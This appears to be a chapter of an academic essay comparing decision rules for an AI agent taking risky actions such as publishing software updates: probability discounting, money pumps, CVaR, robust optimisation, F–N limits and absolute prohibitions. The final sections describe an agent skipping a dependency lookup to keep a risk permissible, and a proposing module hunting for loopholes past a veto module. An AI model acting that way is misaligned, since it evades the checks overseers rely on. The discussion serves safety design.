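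The simplest version of the rule removes each outcome whose probability is below the threshold and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add to one. The result depends on what counts as one outcome. Suppose an update will break between one and three million programs, and each of the two million exact numbers has a probability of one in two million. An agent with a threshold of one in a million would ignore all of them, although the update is certain to break at least a million programs. If the agent grouped the numbers into "one to two million" and "two to three million", it would ignore neither range. Barrington (2022) also objects in *Deontological decision theory* that ignoring possibilities makes decisions depend on how the agent partitions them.

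The simple rule can also favour an update that is plainly worse. In an example adapted from Kosonen, the threshold is 3%. One update has a 50% chance of breaking 10 programs and a 1% chance of breaking 100, while another has a 49% chance of breaking 10 and a 2% chance of breaking 100. After removing the larger accidents and scaling up the remaining probabilities, the agent expects 5.05 broken programs from the first update and 5.00 from the second. It therefore publishes the second, even though the only difference is that one percentage point of probability has moved from breaking 10 programs to breaking 100.

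Kosonen's better versions apply the threshold to the chance of *at least* a given amount. For harm, the expected number of victims equals the sum

P(K ≥ 1) + P(K ≥ 2) + P(K ≥ 3) + …

and the agent leaves out every term below the threshold. If two updates then tie, it compares their full expected totals. This gives the right answer in both examples. It also turns the threshold into a cap on size. With the power law for breaches (α = 0.7) and a threshold of one in a million, the agent ignores victims beyond about the 370 millionth and expects about 1,240. With Buffon's threshold, it stops at about 520,000 and expects 170. The designer has avoided choosing a cap on the number of victims only by choosing one on the probability.

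The agent also has to subtract the baseline before it applies the threshold. Otherwise, if it sees a 1% chance that some unrelated disaster will harm 10¹⁵ people, it can't ignore R, because totals of that size are no longer improbable. Kosonen favours comparing with a baseline for this reason, although the comparison can violate stochastic dominance.

### Money pumps

Even the better versions violate independence, the principle that if one option is better than another, it remains better when both are mixed with the same chance of a third. Kosonen shows how someone could exploit an agent that violates it.

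Suppose the threshold is 2% and the agent holds a ticket. With 98% probability the ticket pays $1. Otherwise it gives the agent a gamble with even odds of winning $1 or losing $1 million. Overall, the ticket has a 99% chance of winning $1 and a 1% chance of losing $1 million, and the agent ignores the loss. An exploiter then promises to let the agent cancel the gamble if it comes up. The agent would accept, because the loss would then have a 50% chance, which it can't ignore. It foresees that its ticket now amounts to a 98% chance of $1 and a 2% chance of nothing, which it considers worse than the original. It therefore pays a small fee for an identical ticket whose gamble can't be cancelled. It could have had the same result for free by keeping the first ticket and not cancelling the gamble.

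The agent could avoid the fee by resolving in advance to keep the gamble. Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, replies that no reasonable view recommends an even chance of losing $1 million for the sake of $1, and that the loss could be made arbitrarily large. Kosonen concludes that this case makes ignoring small chances less plausible.

*Tiny probabilities of great value* describes a similar trap for fanatics, so the result doesn't favour unbounded expected totals. Suppose an agent owns a lottery with finite prizes but infinite expected value. Whatever it wins, it will later pay $100 to exchange the prize for another such lottery, because it values the lottery above any finite prize. Foreseeing this, it pays $50 now to prevent itself from trading. An agent that maximises expected utility with a bounded utility function avoids both traps.

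The preference behind the trap is dangerous even if nobody offers a maintenance agent such trades. With a threshold of 2%, the agent accepts a 1% chance of any loss, however large, in return for a slightly better chance of a trivial gain. Cibinel (2023) adds that any precise version of the rule either gives verdicts much like the fanatic's or produces circular preferences. Letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't help.

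### A million copies taking the same risk

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that a threshold for ignoring small risks either leads people to ignore what they shouldn't, such as someone's certain death, or can't be used by anyone with limited time and information. Many small risks can also add up to a large one. The National Academies give the example of drinking water that contains hundreds of chemicals, each with a cancer risk of no more than one in ten million a year.

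Software agents can take far more than hundreds of risks. Suppose a million copies of an agent each take an independent one-in-ten-million risk of causing some harm, and each ignores it. The chance that at least one causes the harm is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

A single agent that takes a thousand such risks a day reaches the same figure in under three years.

The designer could apply the threshold to all the copies together. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, argue that the principle has problems whether it is applied to risks one by one or all at once. They are responding to Aven and Seif, who defend it as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice". One drawback for software agents is that if a million copies together may ignore only a one-in-a-million chance, each copy can ignore only chances below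 about one in a trillion, so the rule no longer removes R.

The other drawback is that a threshold for the whole group would catch scattered accidents but miss a simultaneous one caused by a shared fault. If all the copies have the same flaw, there may be a one-in-ten-million chance that every one of them causes the harm. The expected number of incidents is still 0.1, as with independent risks, but the chance of any incident is only one in ten million. This gap is serious because copies of one model are likely to share faults.

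### Medians and other quantiles

Penalising a quantile of harm, such as the median or the 99th percentile, also limits the influence of extreme estimates. An update has at most a 1% chance of exceeding the 99th percentile. Quantiles exist however heavy the tail is. With α at 0.7, the median reach is 2.7 users and the 99th percentile is about 720, whether the cap is one million or eight billion. An agent can estimate both from a modest number of records.

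But a quantile doesn't measure how large the harms beyond it are. An agent that penalises the 99th percentile would choose a 0.9% chance of harming a billion people, which has a penalty of zero, over a 1.1% chance of harming 1,000, which has a penalty of 1,000. Risks that have no penalty individually can also have a large one together. If two independent updates each have a 0.9% chance of breaking a million programs, each has a penalty of zero, but together they have a 1.8% chance of at least one such accident and a penalty of a million.

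A median across users has a related fault. In *Pessimistic Evaluation*, a paper on judging search and recommendation systems, Diaz (2024) points out that raising the worst-served user to the median leaves the median unchanged. A median therefore violates the Pareto principle. Similarly, if an update breaks the programs of 40% of users, the median loss is zero, so sparing all of them would not lower the penalty.

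### Averaging the worst cases

The worst-tail average goes beyond a quantile by including the size of the harm in the tail. In finance it has the name conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR. If T is the total harm and β is the fraction of cases to average, such as 1%, the penalty is

W = the minimum over t of { t + E[max(T − t, 0)]/β }

*A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) credits this form to Rockafellar and Uryasev. The minimum occurs when t is the quantile where the worst fraction β begins, and the other term adds the average excess above t. For P, t is 100 and there is no excess.

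A learning agent could use this formula by simulating many runs, keeping a guess for t, and giving each run a penalty of t + max(T − t, 0)/β. It would then adjust t and its policy together to lower the average penalty. If β is 1%, only about ten runs in every thousand influence the policy once t has settled, so learning is slow.

*Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) gives an equivalent definition of W as the highest expected harm under any probabilities that add to one and make no state more than 1/β times as likely as the agent believes. With β at 1%, the agent can give a disaster up to a hundred times its estimated probability. R then counts as a one-in-ten-million chance, so its score in the table rises from 10⁶ to 10⁸.

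Averaging the worst cases can't produce a finite value when the expected total is infinite. W is at least E[T], because the agent's own probabilities are among those the definition allows, and at most E[T]/β, because no probability rises by more than a factor of 1/β. W is therefore infinite exactly when E[T] is. With α at 0.7, the worst-1% average is about 19,000 users with a cap of one million and about 310,000 with a cap of eight billion, so the cap matters as much as it did for the expected total.

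This rule removes the incentive to gamble that a bounded penalty creates. In the earlier case of the failing network, where one method harms a million people and the other has a 99.8% chance of harming a billion, the worst-1% averages are a million and a billion, so the agent chooses the first method. But the rule ignores everything outside the worst 1%. A 1% chance of harming a million people and the certainty of harming a million both score a million, so the agent has no reason to prefer the 1% chance.

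A designer can correct this by mixing the worst-tail average with the ordinary one:

(1 − ε)·E[T] + ε·W

*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) derives this mixture as the worst expected value when each state's true probability can differ from its estimate within set limits. If ε is 0.1, a 1% chance of harming a million scores 109,000, while harming a million for certain scores a million. R scores 10.9 million, so the agent still chooses P over R.

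Focusing on the tail also doesn't settle whether to add or average the harm across users. In the example of a package with either one user or 99, update X makes a lone author lose a day, and update Y makes 99 users lose half a day each. Over the worst 1% of cases, total harm is 1 day for X and 49.5 for Y, but average harm is 1 day for X and 0.5 for Y. Penalizing total harm therefore still favors X, while penalizing average harm still favors Y.

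### When the probabilities themselves are doubtful

An agent that doesn't trust its probabilities at all can use robust optimisation, which *On Optimization over Tail Distributions* (2017) describes as seeking the best result in the worst scenario within a stated set of possibilities. The penalty is then the maximum of T(s) over the states s in that set, similar to the worst-case version of the considerate agent. The agent could learn this penalty by training against an adversary that picks the state, without estimating probabilities.

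The ranking of actions then depends on which states the designer includes. If these include far-fetched states in which any action, even correcting a spelling mistake, harms 10¹⁵ people, all actions have the same score. Ties also occur in practice. Diaz reports that when judges compared search systems by their worst result in one 2021 competition, 83% of the entries tied. He proposes leximin, which breaks ties by comparing the next-worst results, continuing until two results differ. Leximin would break some of the ties between actions if applied to states of the world, but it still ignores probability, so it would choose the certainty of harming 999,999 people over a one-in-a-billion chance of harming a million.

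Distributionally robust optimisation is a compromise, in which the agent is unsure of the probabilities but not completely ignorant of them. The penalty is

the maximum of E_q[T] over all distributions q in a set B

where B usually contains every distribution within some distance of the agent's best estimate p. A common choice, the χ² distance, is the average of ½(q/p − 1)², weighted by p. If the distance can be at most δ and δ is small, the penalty works out as

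E[T] + √(2δ × the variance of T)

With δ at 0.005, the agent allows for typical errors of about 10% in its probabilities. This leaves P at 100 and doubles Q to about 20,000, but it raises R from a million to about 3.2 billion, as if R's probability were three thousand times higher. R rises this much because the distance is an average, and a huge relative error in a very rare state adds almost nothing to it.

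The χ² penalty is infinite whenever the variance is, so it is more fragile than the expected total. A power law with α = 1.3, the estimate for blackouts, has a finite mean but an infinite χ² penalty. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (2025) finds a related effect when it applies the same distance to worst-tail averages. As the fraction β shrinks, the robust average of a heavy-tailed quantity grows strictly faster than the ordinary average, roughly as the square of the latter.

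To learn such a penalty, an agent could simulate runs, give more weight to the harmful ones up to the permitted distance, improve its policy against those weights and repeat. This would often miss the disasters that the formula exaggerates. The 2025 paper on tail risk evaluates its formulas with a million random samples. That many simulations of R would have only a 0.1% chance of including the disaster. If none included it, the agent couldn't give it extra weight, and the penalty would ignore it as a threshold would.

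Wasserstein distances partly avoid this. They measure how far the recorded cases would have to move to turn one distribution into another, so they allow for outcomes that nobody has seen. But if the recorded quantity is simply the number of people harmed, and the cases may move by 100 people on average, the worst expected harm for each update is its recorded average plus 100. The extra caution may stop the agent from publishing, but it can't help the agent choose the safer of two updates.

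### Limits on how often accidents of each size happen

Industrial safety offers a different approach, which is to limit the whole distribution instead of reducing it to one number. An F–N curve shows the frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. (N here is the number killed, not the counted population.) Regulators can compare the curve with a criterion line, which sets the highest acceptable frequency for each size of accident. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the line is usually straight:

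F = L/Nᵃ

L is the limit for accidents that kill at least one person, and a is the slope. Høj explains in *F-N Criterion lines* that a slope of 1 means that frequency multiplied by deaths is the same at every point on the line. With a slope of 2, an accident ten times as large has to be a hundred times as rare.

The slope determines whether obeying the limit also limits the expected total. With a slope of 2, an agent's chance of harming at least k people in a year can't exceed L/k², so its expected number of victims is at most about 1.64L, however many people it could affect. With a slope of 1, the chance can't exceed L/k, and the expected number could be about 23L if the agent can affect at most eight billion people, or infinite if there is no maximum. A designer who worries about heavy tails therefore has a reason to choose a slope above 1, even if they don't consider large accidents especially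 bad.

In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, Evans and Verlander (1997) object that these limits are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. They would instead minimise expected disutility, meaning the average harm from accidents. Updates can show both faults. Suppose the slope is 1 and L is 10%, so an update can have at most a 10% chance of breaking any program and a 0.1% chance of breaking 100 or more. An update with an 11% chance of breaking exactly one program fails, although its expected harm is only 0.11 programs. An update passes if its chance of breaking at least N programs is just below the line for every N up to eight billion, although its expected harm is about 2.3 programs.

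The inconsistency appears when adding the same risk to two options reverses their ranking, much as mixing did for the agent with the ticket. Update A has a 9% chance of breaking one program, and update B has a 0.08% chance of breaking 100. Both pass, but B ranks better because it has lower expected harm and stays further below the limit. Now suppose publishing either update also carries a separate 0.05% chance of breaking 100 programs. A still passes, but B fails because its chance of breaking at least 100 is now 0.13%.

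These limits could still be useful to an AI agent because engineers can check the part of the curve that covers small accidents against past releases, without estimating a mean. The limits also allow more than two responses. The framework that Risktec describes has an unacceptable region, a broadly acceptable one, and a region between them where a risk is tolerable only if reducing it is impracticable or would cost far more than it is worth. An agent could publish updates in the acceptable region, refuse those in the unacceptable one, and use a staged release or ask a person about the rest.

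F–N limits don't solve the problem of R, though. With a slope of 1, the limit would permit R only if L were at least a million, and L can't exceed one if it is a probability. A chemical plant avoids this problem because an accident can kill only the people within range. A staged release similarly limits how many people a software fault can affect, provided faults can't spread. If each of a million copies has its own limit, the total frequency can be a million times that limit, so the designer would have to set one limit for all the copies and divide it among them.

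### Absolute prohibitions

Some harms seem to call for a prohibition instead of a penalty. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, argues for training AI systems to refuse certain acts however much value they would produce. A system that would kill millions of innocent people is much more likely to be misaligned than to be doing what its designers would want. The argument also applies to P and R, because an agent that deliberately harms 100 people on the basis of a one-in-a-billion chance is more likely to have made an error than to have found a justified exception.

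Almost any action has some chance of killing someone, so a prohibition on killing needs a rule about risk. Barrington calculates the expected violation of a duty, such as the expected number of people killed, and rounds it to the nearest multiple of some number n. Acts with the lowest rounded violation are permissible, and the agent chooses between them by expected value. The expected number of deaths from driving to the shop rounds to zero, so the benefit of the trip can justify it.

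Barrington gives no general probability at which a prohibition should begin. He lets n depend on the context, and he only stipulates the 1% risk of killing that he treats as acceptable in one example. On his view, no single probability can be the threshold, because a given chance of killing a billion people has to count for more than the same chance of killing one. If n is 0.002, the prohibition starts at an expected 0.001 deaths, which is equivalent to a 0.1% chance of killing one person, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing a million, or a one-in-10¹⁸ chance of killing 10¹⁵. R is therefore far beyond the limit if its victims die, and an agent forced to choose among the three actions would still pick P.

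The alternative is to prohibit any action with more than, say, a 0.1% chance of harming 100 or more people. This rules out P and Q and permits R, which matches most people's intuitions. However, it treats 100 victims and a billion alike. It also lets risks accumulate. If a million copies each took a 0.09% risk, they would cause about 900 such accidents. Barrington recognises the problem for a single agent, which could split one forbidden act into many permitted ones, and suggests rounding probabilities more finely once the agent has taken some risk. Copies would need a shared record of their total risk. If they will make a billion decisions and the designer can tolerate a 1% chance of disaster overall, each decision can carry a risk of only about one in 100 billion, which is too low for any test to confirm.

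A prohibition that applies only above a certain level of risk can also give an agent a reason to avoid information. In Barrington's example, Ronnie points a revolver with one bullet in its 100 chambers at Amber. If the loaded chamber is in place, pulling the trigger will kill her, but not pulling it will let many other people die. If an empty chamber is in place, pulling will only frighten her. Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. If he knew which chamber was in place, he should not pull in either case. Because he doesn't know, the 1% risk is permissible, and he should pull because of the lives at stake. Barrington considers this acceptable for an absolutist. The same reasoning would give a software agent a reason to publish an update before looking up the package's dependencies, since the lookup might show that the risk is too high to be permitted. A designer could guard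 against this by requiring the lookup before every release.

Barrington suggests two ways to train such an agent. One is to punish it for the risk it takes instead of the result. A system that prescribes a painkiller with a 50% chance of killing the patient would then lose reward even if the patient recovers. The other is to train two modules, one that proposes actions to maximise reward and another that vetoes those with unacceptable risks. The proposing module learns that blocked actions earn it nothing, but, as Barrington says of constraints in general, it also has an incentive to look for loopholes. If it makes thousands of proposals, those that pass will include the ones whose reach the vetoing module underestimates most, so the veto needs a wider margin than the module's average error would suggest.
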